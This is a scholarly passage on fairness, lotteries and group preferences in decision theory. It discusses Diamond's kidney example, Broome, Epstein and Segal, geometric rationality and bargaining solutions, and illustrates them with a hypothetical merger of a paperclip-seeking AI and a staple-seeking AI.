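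If two people have equal claims to some money, each should get half. When a good can't be divided, Broome thinks fairness requires a lottery as a substitute, with each person's chance proportional to the strength of their claim, as Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. A and B should each have a 50% chance of getting the kidney, but if A's claim were twice as strong as B's, A should have a two-thirds chance. The healthy person in the transplant example presumably has a much stronger claim to their own kidneys than anyone else does, so Broome's theory explains what is wrong with the swap without relying on when nature's lottery took place.

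Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey describe a planner that draws a member of the group at random and chooses as that member would. It runs the same lottery if its weights match the strengths of the claims. They present it as doing what Diamond asks for, and with equal weights it does give each patient a 50% chance. But the planner randomizes because its rule requires it to, whereas Diamond argued that the group has a reason to prefer the coin toss.

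*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as holding that equal claimants are treated with perfect fairness so long as they get the same amount, even if they get nothing. By this standard, throwing the kidney away is perfectly fair but tossing a coin for it isn't, because only one claimant gets it. Harsanyi was therefore right that the toss leaves an inequality. Broome answers that the loser has at least had an equal chance, which partly satisfies their claim. The remaining unfairness is worth accepting because someone gets a kidney.

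Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness to the one. The coin is most attractive in Diamond's example because tossing it there sacrifices no other good.

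The theory depends on the idea that a chance of a kidney is worth something to a person who doesn't get one. A skeptic could say that B, having lost, is as badly off as if A had received the kidney without a toss. If Broome is right, B has been treated better, and this treatment might then count as part of the outcome. It is also hard to see how anyone would measure the strength of claims precisely enough to set unequal odds. This doesn't matter for A and B, since everyone agrees their claims are equal.

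### Diamond's coin and the coin in a merger

In Diamond's example, an impartial judge who doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney wants to toss a coin for it. The patients needn't want the toss, since A would oppose it if the government was going to give A the kidney. In a merger, nobody is impartial. The paperclip AI wants paperclips and the staple AI wants staples, and both accept the coin because neither can get the other to agree to a deal that favors it more.

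To see how much the two cases can differ, suppose that a successor devoted to staples would succeed with probability 0.65 instead of 0.88, with everything else unchanged.

| Plan | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Successor pursues paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Successor pursues staples | 0 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Fair coin decides | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.3875 |

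An impartial judge with equal weights is no longer indifferent, because paperclips score 0.45 and staples 0.325. Diamond's judge might still prefer the coin if the difference were small. If the coin is strictly better at an exact tie, and the judge's preferences are continuous, a slight advantage for one side won't change the ranking. But here the coin's weighted sum is 0.0625, or about 14%, lower than that of paperclips, so a judge who cares only a little about fairness would choose paperclips.

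The AIs still need the coin, or another lottery with suitable odds. The staple AI would get nothing from a successor that pursues paperclips, so it would go to war. The coin raises the staple AI's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.325 and the paperclip AI's from 0.40 to 0.45.

The staple AI would still refuse if Diamond were wrong and an impartial group should satisfy independence and see no value in fair chances. It keeps its resources because it prefers 0.30 to 0, not because the successor would be unfair. Each AI satisfies independence, and, as before, only their preferences as a pair conflict with it.

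Even Harsanyi's judge would recommend the coin under these conditions. The judge would most prefer a successor that pursues paperclips, but the staple AI can prevent that. If the remaining choice is between the coin and war, the coin has the higher weighted sum, 0.3875 compared with 0.35.

Diamond's objection can also hold where a merger doesn't need a coin toss. If a war would certainly destroy both AIs, each has a fallback of 0, so the staple AI neither gains nor loses by joining a merger that pursues only paperclips. It might still bargain for a share of the prospects, but it can't claim that it would do better alone. A judge who agrees with Diamond would still want a lottery, because a side that can't defend itself may have just as good a claim.

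The odds are also set differently. For Broome they depend on the strength of each party's claim, while in a merger they depend on bargaining and on what each agent could get without a deal. An AI that could win 60% of the time by starting a war will demand at least a 60% chance of achieving its goal, whether or not it deserves one. Two AIs might well agree on odds that an impartial judge would consider very unfair.

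Sometimes both motives lead to the same draw. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *On the fair division of a random object*, describe two repairmen, *a* and *b*, whose pay doesn't depend on how many jobs they do, so each wants as little work as possible. A quarter of the jobs come from town A, where each job takes 1 unit of effort for *a* or 5 for *b*. Another quarter come from town B (5 for *a* or 3 for *b*), and the other half come from town C (5 for *a* or 4 for *b*). In the first three rows of this table, *a* does the jobs in town A and *b* does those in town B.

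| Who does the jobs in town C | Expected cost to a | Expected cost to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Always a | 2.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| a with probability 3/8, otherwise b | 1.19 | 2 | 3.19 |
| Fair coin for every job, in all three towns | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Giving b every job in town C has the lowest total cost, but b would then do worse than with a coin toss for each job. Bogomolnaia and colleagues require that nobody do worse than that, and the plan in the third row meets this requirement at the lowest total cost. No fixed weight on a's costs selects this plan, because a manager who uses a weight above 4/9 will always send b to town C, and one who uses a lower weight will always send a. If the repairmen could insist on a coin toss for every job, one or the other would reject each of these fixed assignments, so they would need a lottery for town C. A manager who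 cares about fair prospects would hold the same lottery even if the repairmen had no such power.

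## What would a group that strictly prefers the coin be maximizing?

A group that wants to toss a coin for Diamond's kidney can't be maximizing a weighted sum of the patients' utilities, but it may still be maximizing something. The simplest candidates apply a concave function to each patient's expected utility and then add the results. A concave function has a graph that bends downward, so each extra unit of input adds less than the one before. With the square root, for example, the group maximizes

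V = √(A's expected utility) + √(B's expected utility).

If A gets the kidney for certain, V is √1 + √0 = 1. A fair coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, so V is √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. The coin raises B's term by 0.71 and lowers A's by only 0.29.

### Equal chances and equal results

The coin's score depends on whether the group averages before or after taking square roots. A group could instead take the square root of the utility each patient ends up with, add the two, and average over the results of the draw. The coin would then score only 1, because either result leaves one patient with 1 and the other with 0. The drug from the earlier example, which gives each patient 0.5 for certain, would score about 1.41 and rank above the coin, whereas averaging first ranks the two equally.

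| What the group maximizes | Kidney to A | Fair coin | Drug for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots of expected utilities | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Expected sum of square roots of realized utilities | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

A group that follows the last rule values equal results but not equal chances. It maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies independence, but it violates Pareto indifference by preferring the drug to the coin when neither patient does. Harsanyi recommended this tradeoff to people who wanted more equality. The rule in the middle row satisfies Pareto indifference but violates independence.

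Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, derive the middle rule from another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which an observer judges policies without knowing which member of society she will be. If A gets the kidney for certain, she has a 50% chance of being A and so of getting it. If a coin decides, her overall chance is still 50%, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. Grant and colleagues let her distinguish between "accidents of birth", which determine who she is, and "life chances", which determine what happens to that person. They require independence of each person for life chances and of the observer for accidents of birth, but not for mixtures of the two. She then maximizes

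V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

where zᵢ is her chance of becoming person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is some increasing function. The functions are concave if and only if she prefers life chances to accidents of birth. If she is indifferent between them, V reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Harsanyi's reply that nature's lottery of birth already provides enough randomness assumes that an even chance of being born as the patient who gets the kidney is as good as being born as either patient and then having an even chance of getting it. Someone who agrees with Diamond can reject that assumption without making a mistake in probability, although the theorem is no argument against it.

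A companion paper by Grant, Kajii and colleagues studies a family of rules that can express a dislike of unequal results. If the available prospects are varied enough, only weighted sums belong to both families. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) applies the first idea. It derives a measure that transforms the expected utility of each group in society, averages across groups, and then reverses the transformation.

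### Epstein and Segal's theorem

A group that maximizes any of many functions of its members' expected utilities would prefer the coin, and there is no special reason to choose the square root. Epstein and Segal narrow the choice with four axioms. They assume that each individual maximizes expected utility and that the group can rank all lotteries consistently.

- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds P at least as good as Q, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers P, the group strictly prefers it.
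- Continuity: the group's ranking doesn't jump when probabilities change by tiny amounts.
- Mixture symmetry: if P ~ Q, then tP + (1 − t)Q ~ (1 − t)P + tQ for every t from 0 to 1.
- Randomization preference: if P ~ Q, but one individual prefers P and another prefers Q, then ½P + ½Q ≻ P.

Mixture symmetry replaces independence. It requires a group that is indifferent about which patient gets the kidney to also be indifferent between giving A a two-thirds chance and giving B a two-thirds chance. Epstein and Segal argue that preferring the lottery that favors A would contradict the judgment that the two patients' claims are equally strong. Independence is a stronger condition because it makes both lotteries exactly as good as giving the kidney to A outright.

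The axiom can't be extended to three lotteries in the obvious way. The extended rule would say that if P, Q and R are equally good, the group must be indifferent when P and Q swap probabilities while R keeps its own. But R could be Q under another name, and then the rule makes every mixture of P and Q equally good, so the group can no longer strictly prefer the coin. Epstein and Segal therefore restrict the axiom to two lotteries.

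They prove that the four axioms hold if and only if the group's ranking can be represented by a quadratic function W of the individuals' expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. For two people, quadratic means that W has the form

W = a·u₁² + b·u₂² + c·u₁u₂ + d·u₁ + e·u₂,

with fixed numbers a to e. Strictly increasing means that W rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses. Strictly quasi-concave means that if two different pairs of expected utilities score the same, the point halfway between them scores higher.

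As the odds between P and Q change, the pair of expected utilities moves along a straight line, so a quadratic W traces a parabola. If both ends of the parabola are at the same height, it is symmetric around the middle, as mixture symmetry requires. Quasi-concavity makes it peak there, so the fair coin is the unique best lottery. Proving that only a quadratic function works is harder, and relies on earlier work by Epstein, Segal and Soo Hong Chew on individual choice.

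A simple example is

W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂.

Giving the kidney to A scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and so does giving it to B. A fair coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. If A's chance is p, the score is 1 + p(1 − p), so odds of 70 to 30 score 1.21 and odds of 90 to 10 score 1.09.

This group will give up some of the kidney's value for fairness. Suppose organizing the draw delays the operation and makes the kidney less valuable to whoever gets it. The group still prefers the draw as long as each patient's expected utility is above about 0.414, so it would give up as much as 17% of the kidney's value, while a group that maximizes the sum wouldn't give up any.

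With the original success rates, W is 0.90 for paperclips, 0.88 for staples and about 1.09 for a fair coin. A successor that maximizes W would toss the coin unprompted, as Dai wanted.

Epstein and Segal also describe a family of functions that treat everyone alike. For two people with positive utilities, it is

W = A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where A is at least 0 and less than 1. At A = 1, W would be (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options just as the sum does. Below 1, W is proportional to the square of the average expected utility minus a multiple of the variance between people. The two kidney policies have the same average, but the coin removes the variance.

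### Geometric rationality

Another way to reward balanced prospects is to multiply expected utilities instead of adding them. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of forum posts, groups together several methods that maximize a geometric mean, including Nash bargaining and the Kelly rule for sizing bets. For two parties with weights w and 1 − w, the group maximizes

G = U₁ʷ × U₂¹⁻ʷ,

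where U₁ and U₂ are expected utilities that are never negative. Each party's utility is first averaged over outcomes in the ordinary way, and only then does the group take the geometric mean across parties. If it multiplied the utilities within each outcome first, the coin toss for the kidney would score 0, since one patient always ends up with nothing.

Maximizing G is equivalent to maximizing w log U₁ + (1 − w) log U₂, which is another sum of concave functions of expected utilities. When the frontier is flat and the paperclip AI has weight w, the best lottery gives paperclips a probability of exactly w, whatever the two success rates are. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.50 increases that probability by one percentage point, whereas with a weighted sum the same change moves all the probability from staples to paperclips.

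With two parties and equal weights, G ranks options by the product U₁U₂, which is the A = 0 case of Epstein and Segal's family. With unequal weights, G violates mixture symmetry because it is indifferent between the two ways of awarding the kidney, which both score 0, but prefers odds of w to 1 − w over the reverse. That may be an advantage if one claim is stronger. With three or more parties, the product is no longer quadratic, even with equal weights.

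In one of Garrabrant's examples, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if those were the only options. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They will take the offer if it comes, but they need a back-up plan in case it doesn't.

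| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.302 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta as the back-up to an 80% chance of California. This violates independence, which says that mixing both cities with the same chance of California shouldn't change their ranking. A weighted sum can't produce this reversal, because with these numbers it ranks Atlanta higher in both cases if Alice has more than half the weight, and Boston higher if she has less.

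The reversal happens because the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities depends on proportional changes in each. Without California, moving from Boston to Atlanta doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's by 60%, so the product falls. With California likely, the same change in the back-up raises Alice's expected utility by 20% and lowers Bob's by only 7%. Bob's prospects are already so good that favoring Alice in the remaining cases raises the product. The couple switches to Atlanta as the back-up once the chance of California is above one in eight.

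The example assumes that Bob can't compensate Alice with less sacrifice. If he could promise her enough money or free time to make up for Boston, they might both prefer that to moving to Atlanta. The couple would also do better by drawing lots if California were impossible. A one-third chance of Atlanta gives each of them 0.4, for a product of 0.16.

### Fairness and independence

The couple's reversal doesn't depend on the details of the product. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, risk preferences and independence*, show that even very weak forms of ex ante fairness conflict with independence. They consider one person's preferences about money for "me" and "you". Suppose I would rather have 8 for me and 5 for you than 7 each. Now suppose we toss a coin, and on heads I get 1,000 and you get nothing. I might then prefer 7 each on tails, since you would do so badly on heads.

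Fudenberg and Levine call this ex ante fairness for you. With ex ante fairness for me, by contrast, I take advantage of you on tails only because I do badly on heads. Either pattern violates independence by definition, since the result on heads is the same in both lotteries I am comparing. Five leading economic models of fairness describe preferences over outcomes that are certain. Extending them to lotteries by taking expected utilities imposes independence, so all five lose any concern for fair chances.

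A further theorem concerns equal results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses two coin tosses, one in which we do well or badly together and one in which exactly one of us does well. Our expected utilities are the same in both, so no function of them can rank one toss above the other. Someone who prefers the first toss because we share the same fate must care about something other than our expected utilities.

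Fudenberg and Levine prove that no transitive preferences can combine three properties:

1. I prefer at least one toss in which we do well or badly together to the corresponding toss in which our fortunes are opposite.
2. My ranking of lotteries over my own money doesn't change when your two possible results swap places.
3. It doesn't matter which result is labeled heads and which tails.

Suppose you get 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The first and third properties together imply that I want to win on heads too. Now suppose your results are swapped, so that you win on tails. The second property implies that I still want to win on heads, but then I win exactly when you lose, which contradicts the first property.

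A person can care about both kinds of fairness by giving up the second property. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derives a rule that does this from axioms:

V = δ × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (expected value of U(payoffs)).

U is the person's own payoff minus a penalty for envy or guilt, and δ is how much the person cares about equal chances relative to equal results. Saito's example is a man who finds a single Super Bowl ticket and wonders whether to tell his brother. If the ticket is worth 1, and the finder loses 1 to envy when only his brother goes and 0.8 to guilt when only he goes, then keeping the ticket scores 0.2. A coin toss scores 0.5 if the finder cares only about equal chances and −0.4 if he cares only about equal results, so he tosses the coin if δ is above two-thirds.

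Some people do make such choices. Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 people could keep a euro, give it to the Red Cross, or settle the matter by an even lottery. A quarter chose the lottery, which an expected-utility agent would do only if indifferent between keeping the euro and giving it away.

According to *Social preferences and expected utility* (Ismail and Peeters, 2023), a player in a game who likes randomization for social reasons can still satisfy the expected-utility axioms if a selfish dislike of randomization exactly offsets that liking. Such a player doesn't strictly prefer the coin overall, so this doesn't reconcile the axioms with a group's strict preference for it.

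In a merger, a concern for equal results can lead the successor to a choice that both parents would reject, while a concern for equal chances need not. A successor with even a slight preference for the parents to succeed or fail together might choose a 49% chance that both succeed over a fair coin toss that decides which one succeeds. Both parents would object, because each cares only about its own expected utility and would have a 50% chance with the toss. A successor that maximizes an increasing function of the parents' expected utilities never chooses an option when both parents would prefer another available one.

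### Bargaining solutions as group preferences

Nash's solution maximizes a product of gains, but a group whose favorite option is always the one the solution selects can't have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove this in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, for both Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Their proof works the same way as Diamond's example. If the possible results are (1, 0), (0, 1) and mixtures of the two, and the fallback is (0, 0), both solutions select (0.5, 0.5), which is the coin toss. An arbitrator whose favorite options matched either solution would strictly prefer the coin to both awards, which independence forbids. The argument applies to any efficient solution that treats symmetric parties alike.

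According to *Independence of irrelevant alternatives and revealed group preferences* (1991), a continuous rule for two parties that always picks a point on the Pareto frontier maximizes some fixed function if and only if it meets Nash's condition that removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice. Nash's solution meets this condition and maximizes the product of the gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't meet it, so there is no fixed function that it maximizes.

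The example of the mountain and the plain shows the difference. With fallbacks of 0, both solutions choose the compromise, (0.8, 0.8). If we rule out every plan that gives the astronomer AI more than 0.8, the compromise is still available and Nash's solution still selects it. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.67, 0.83), because the most the astronomer AI can get has fallen from 1 to 0.8. No fixed ranking of results could produce both of these Kalai–Smorodinsky choices.

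Peitler and Schlag think an arbitrator should satisfy independence. Their replacement sets each party's utility to 0 at its fallback and to 1 at the best result the other side would accept, then maximizes the sum. This gives a reasonable answer when the frontier is curved, but it doesn't settle the case of paperclips and staples. Both AIs would accept any chance of paperclips from 0.444 to 0.659. As the chance rises across that range, the paperclip AI's rescaled utility rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the staple AI's falls steadily from 1 to 0. The sum is always 1, so all the odds in the range tie.

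One could object that these rules describe procedures for settling conflicts between the members of a couple or a merged AI, not preferences. On this view, a procedure can be sensible without meeting standards of rationality designed for preferences, and calling it a preference makes it look like a rival to expected utility theory. The objection holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which doesn't rank results at all. It is less convincing for Epstein and Segal's function, which ranks every lottery consistently. Anyone who refuses to call this ranking a preference because it violates independence is assuming that Diamond is wrong.

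What the agents build matters more than the choice of word. If the paperclip and staple AIs use Nash's rule as a procedure, they apply it once, hold the draw, and build a successor that pursues only paperclips or only staples. If they instead give the successor W as its goal, it may hold another lottery whenever the two AIs' interests conflict, including in situations they didn't foresee. Only the second design requires a successor that violates independence.

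### Zero points and scales

Changing the zero point or scale of an agent's utility function doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it can change a group's choices. For the couple, adding 1 to all of Bob's utilities changes the products to 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 for Atlanta and 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 for Boston. The couple now prefer Atlanta, although neither person's preferences have changed. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change the couple's choice, just as with Nash's rule.

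| Rule, with its formula held fixed | Adding a constant to one party's utility | Multiplying one party's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Geometric mean | Can change the choice | No effect |
| W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |

Epstein and Segal acknowledge this dependence. If someone measures utilities differently, a different quadratic function represents the same group ranking. Their symmetric functions can therefore be called impartial only if everyone's utility is measured on a common scale, where it makes sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another.

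The zero point also determines how much the group will sacrifice for fairness. W = (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂) − 1 ranks options the same way as a product of utilities whose zeros lie one unit below the worst result. If the zeros lie ten units below, the product is close to a simple sum, and the group will give up only about 2% of the kidney's value for a fair draw. If the zeros are at the worst result, giving A the kidney for certain scores 0, so the group would rather give each patient a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise throw the kidney away. Hardly anyone who shares Diamond's intuition would go that far. The group would also violate strong Pareto, because when B has no chance of getting the kidney, nothing that happens to A affects the score.

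Anyone who multiplies utilities therefore has to choose the zeros first. *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences* (Sprumont 2018) presents a method for combining the preferences of people with different beliefs, which fixes a zero for every possible preference before combining any of them. In a merger, the obvious zero is each agent's fallback, as in Nash's solution, so a plan that leaves one side no better off than war scores 0.

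A successor that sets its zeros somewhere other than the fallbacks can be fair by its own standard and still be unacceptable to one of the AIs. Suppose staples succeed with probability 0.65 and the fallbacks are 0.40 and 0.30. If the zeros are set at failure, W is highest when paperclips have a 71% chance in the draw. The staple AI then has a 19% chance of success, which is below either fallback, so it would choose war. If the zeros are set at the fallbacks, the product of the gains is highest when paperclips have a 49% chance in the draw, and both AIs accept.

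## Can fairness be written into the outcomes instead?

Epstein and Segal's group wants to toss the coin because it has given up independence. A group may be able to keep all the axioms and still want the toss if it describes its options in more detail. In the argument against Diamond, "the kidney goes to A" is the same outcome whether A wins it in a draw or an official hands it over. If the group counts these as different outcomes, it can value A's winning the draw more highly and prefer the coin without violating any axiom.

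The device is older than Diamond's objection. As Mongin and Pivato recall, the economist Gérard Debreu counted an umbrella when it rains and an umbrella when it is sunny as two commodities, so that theorems about trade under certainty would also cover trade under uncertainty. An outcome can likewise record how a coin landed or what chance each party had, and the two choices lead to quite different successors.

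### Goals that depend on the coin

Suppose the paperclip and staple AIs build their successor before the toss and give it this utility function:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip goal reached | 1 | 0 |
| Staple goal reached | 0 | 1 |

The successor has the paperclip AI's utility function if the coin lands heads and the staple AI's if it lands tails. With the original success rates, pursuing paperclips after heads and staples after tails has an expected utility of ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.88 = 0.89. Always pursuing paperclips has an expected utility of 0.45, and always pursuing staples has 0.44. So the successor strictly prefers to follow the coin, even though it is an ordinary expected-utility agent. Independence ruled out this preference only because paperclips were worth the same after heads as after tails.

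A reply to Garrabrant proposes the same treatment for the couple with the back-up plan, whose joint utility function would depend on whether the job offer comes. According to the reply, it is odd for a group's preferences to change with its own probabilities, and more natural for the group to care about events, perhaps in different ways in different branches. Such a utility function explains why the couple would choose Atlanta if the offer fell through. But it doesn't explain why they would choose Boston if no offer had ever been possible, since there is no offer in either case. To explain both choices, the outcomes would have to include how likely the offer had been.

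The successor in the table doesn't value fairness either. Its utility function refers to one particular toss, so it has no reason to toss another coin when a new conflict comes up. It would also make the coin land heads if it could, because paperclips succeed slightly more often than staples, so the two AIs need a coin that their successor can't influence.

The weights also differ between the branches, which is a more general problem. The paperclip AI has a weight of 1 after heads and 0 after tails. But by Harsanyi's theorem, a successor that satisfies the axioms and respects everything its parents agree on must use the same weights for every outcome. The difference does no harm with paperclips and staples, because neither AI has anything worth trading, but it can be wasteful in other cases.

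Suppose two agents share a fast computer and a large one. The fast one is worth 2 units of utility to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the large one is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Their successor weights the first agent's utility by 0.75 after heads and 0.25 after tails, and the second agent's by the remainder. After heads, it assigns both computers to the first agent, because even the large one adds 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 to the weighted total if the first agent gets it and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if the second does. After tails, it assigns both to the second agent. Before the coin toss, each agent's expected utility is 1.5.

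Both agents would do better with a trade across the branches: the first gives up the large computer after heads, and the second gives up the fast one after tails. Each would then have 2 for certain. Both want this trade before the toss, but the successor rejects each half of it, because the agent that would give something up always has most of the weight. If the weights were between 1/3 and 2/3 in both branches, the successor would make this trade. But whenever the weights differ at all between the branches, there is some trade of this kind that the successor would reject.

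The agents could arrange such trades themselves before the toss, with contracts that depend on the coin. Mongin and Pivato make a similar point about Debreu's umbrella example, where redefining commodities extends the original theorems only if each redefined commodity has its own market. Critch's shifting weights also differ from branch to branch, but in his case the players disagree about how likely the branches are. Two agents who agree on the coin's odds don't have that reason to change the weights.

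### Outcomes that record the chances

Broome recommended the second kind of finer outcome in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. If a draw is better than an official's decision, there must be something good about it, and a full description of the result should include that good. B ends up without a kidney in both cases, but is treated unfairly only when the official decides. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, compare this to distinguishing a good obtained honestly from one obtained dishonestly.

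For illustration, suppose that having had a fair chance is worth 0.2 to a patient who doesn't get the kidney:

| Outcome | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the kidney, B had no chance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B gets the kidney, A had no chance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A gets the kidney after a fair draw | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B gets the kidney after a fair draw | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The coin toss gives a total utility of 1.2 whichever way the coin lands, so a group that simply adds up the utilities prefers it to giving the kidney to A. Independence still makes the group indifferent between the first outcome, the second and any mixture of the two. But this mixture is no longer a fair draw, because a fair draw leads to the third or fourth outcome.

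Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, argue that a chance can be worth something in itself. In one of their examples, Bob's father has a watch to give away. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged to hear that his sibling will get it. When his father decides to toss a coin instead, Bob is satisfied. He can't value his chance as a means of getting the watch, since he doesn't want it. They also describe a mountain climber who values a climb partly for its danger, although she wants to avoid injury.

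Both examples conflict with a principle that Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, which holds that once you know whether something happened, it shouldn't matter to you how likely it was. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives the example of finding a lottery ticket. You should hope that it comes from a small lottery, but once you know it has won, it would be irrational to care about the lottery's size. That seems right for the ticket, but Bob's case is different because the odds are part of how his father treats him.

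Chance Neutrality is closely connected with the expected-utility formula. Let V measure how desirable something is to patient A. The value of a fair draw is the average value of its possible results, each described together with the chance that A had:

V(draw) = P(win) × V(win, chance ½) + P(lose) × V(lose, chance ½).

Someone who knows that the chance of winning is ½ should believe to degree ½ that A will win. Philosophers call this rule the Principal Principle. By Chance Neutrality, "chance ½" can be struck from the descriptions of the results. That leaves

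V(draw) = ½V(win) + ½V(lose),

which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. So anyone who rejects this formula but thinks that beliefs should follow known chances has to reject Chance Neutrality. With the values in the table, the draw is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6 to A, more than half the value of the kidney. Chances with this property have diminishing returns, since going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty.

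Stefánsson and Bradley's main argument against the formula relies on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would turn down an even bet of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any level of wealth. The formula then implies that with every additional $21 of wealth, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was. This compounds so quickly that the person must also refuse an even bet of losing $145 or gaining any amount of money. Stefánsson and Bradley think it is rational to refuse the small bet and accept a large one.

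A defender of the formula could answer that the mistake is refusing the small bet at every level of wealth. The argument also doesn't support diminishing returns, even if it succeeds. People who refuse favorable bets seem to value an even chance of a prize at less than half the prize.

An example by Daniel Ellsberg provides better evidence. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with five red and five black balls than from one with ten red and black balls in unknown proportions, even though they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second urn. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley (2015) explains this preference by the diminishing returns of chances. The second urn might offer a chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 1. If an even chance is worth 0.6, it is better than a gamble equally likely to give no chance or a certain win, which is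 worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

If chances have diminishing returns for both patients, a group can prefer the coin without a special rule, just by adding up what the patients' prospects are worth to them. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this with rank-dependent utility theory, in which cautious people treat the chance of a good result as smaller than it is. If such people square their chances, for example, an even chance counts as ¼. The coin is then worth 0.25 to each patient, or 0.5 in total, compared with 1 if an official gave the kidney to A. Such a group would toss the coin only if it disliked inequality enough to make up for the loss.

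The sum doesn't always favor a fair coin, however. Suppose A and B both value the kidney itself at 1, but a chance p of getting it is worth √p to A and only p to B. The sum is then highest, at 1.25, when A has a one-in-four chance and B has three in four. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the best odds may be unequal, and suggest that the better odds would go to the person who is keener on taking chances. In this example they go to B, who is less keen. A one-in-four chance already gives A half the value of the kidney, and any increase beyond that is worth more to B.

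### Do the axioms still forbid anything?

Describing outcomes more finely can make almost any behavior consistent with the axioms. An agent that prefers copper to tin, tin to gold and gold to copper seems plainly to violate transitivity, but it may see copper chosen over tin and copper passed over for gold as two different outcomes. If any difference between outcomes may count, no pattern of choices violates the axioms, and saying that an agent satisfies them means nothing.

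Broome therefore counted two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. B has a reason to prefer losing a draw to being passed over, because being passed over is unfair, so these are different outcomes. Ordinarily nobody has a reason to care whether a ton of copper came from a coin toss, so an agent that would rather toss a coin between copper and tin than have either metal outright is still irrational.

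With this limit, the axioms depend on a prior judgment about which preferences are reasonable. Broome used this against "moderate Humeans", who hold that any consistent preferences are rational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humeans by arguing that decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, and can't determine whether that description is legitimate.

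The second view fits mergers better, because an AI may care about things that seem pointless to anyone else. The agents need to settle how outcomes will be described before they build the successor. Otherwise, the successor could redescribe its outcomes afterward to justify anything it did.

Stefánsson and Bradley propose a stricter form of the strategy, which adds only chances to the outcomes. They think this keeps the theory from being empty. But a result's value may still depend on the whole lottery that produced it, so each lottery has its own set of outcomes, and one can reproduce any ranking of lotteries by choosing the values of those outcomes. For instance, one of Epstein and Segal's groups scores a draw at 1 + p(1 − p) when A's chance is p. If we give that value to both possible results of the draw, the group becomes an expected-utility agent. Bradley and Stefánsson grant that their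 theory may be too permissive without further constraints. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, they leave open whether to put chances into the outcomes or to drop the rule that options with equally good outcomes in every state are equally good.

It is easy to write a group's preference for the coin as expected utility, but the values also have to be believable. Losing after a fair draw is plausibly better for B than being passed over, but it is much less plausible that losing after a draw with odds of 51 to 49 is far worse than losing after an even one.

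Finer outcomes also create prospects that can't exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require an agent to rank every lottery over its outcomes, including the one in which "A gets the kidney after a fair draw" is certain, but a draw that A is certain to win isn't fair. The usual way of measuring utilities has the same problem. The utility of a strawberry came from varying the probability of a banana, but nobody can vary the probability of winning a fair draw between two people, because it has to be ½.

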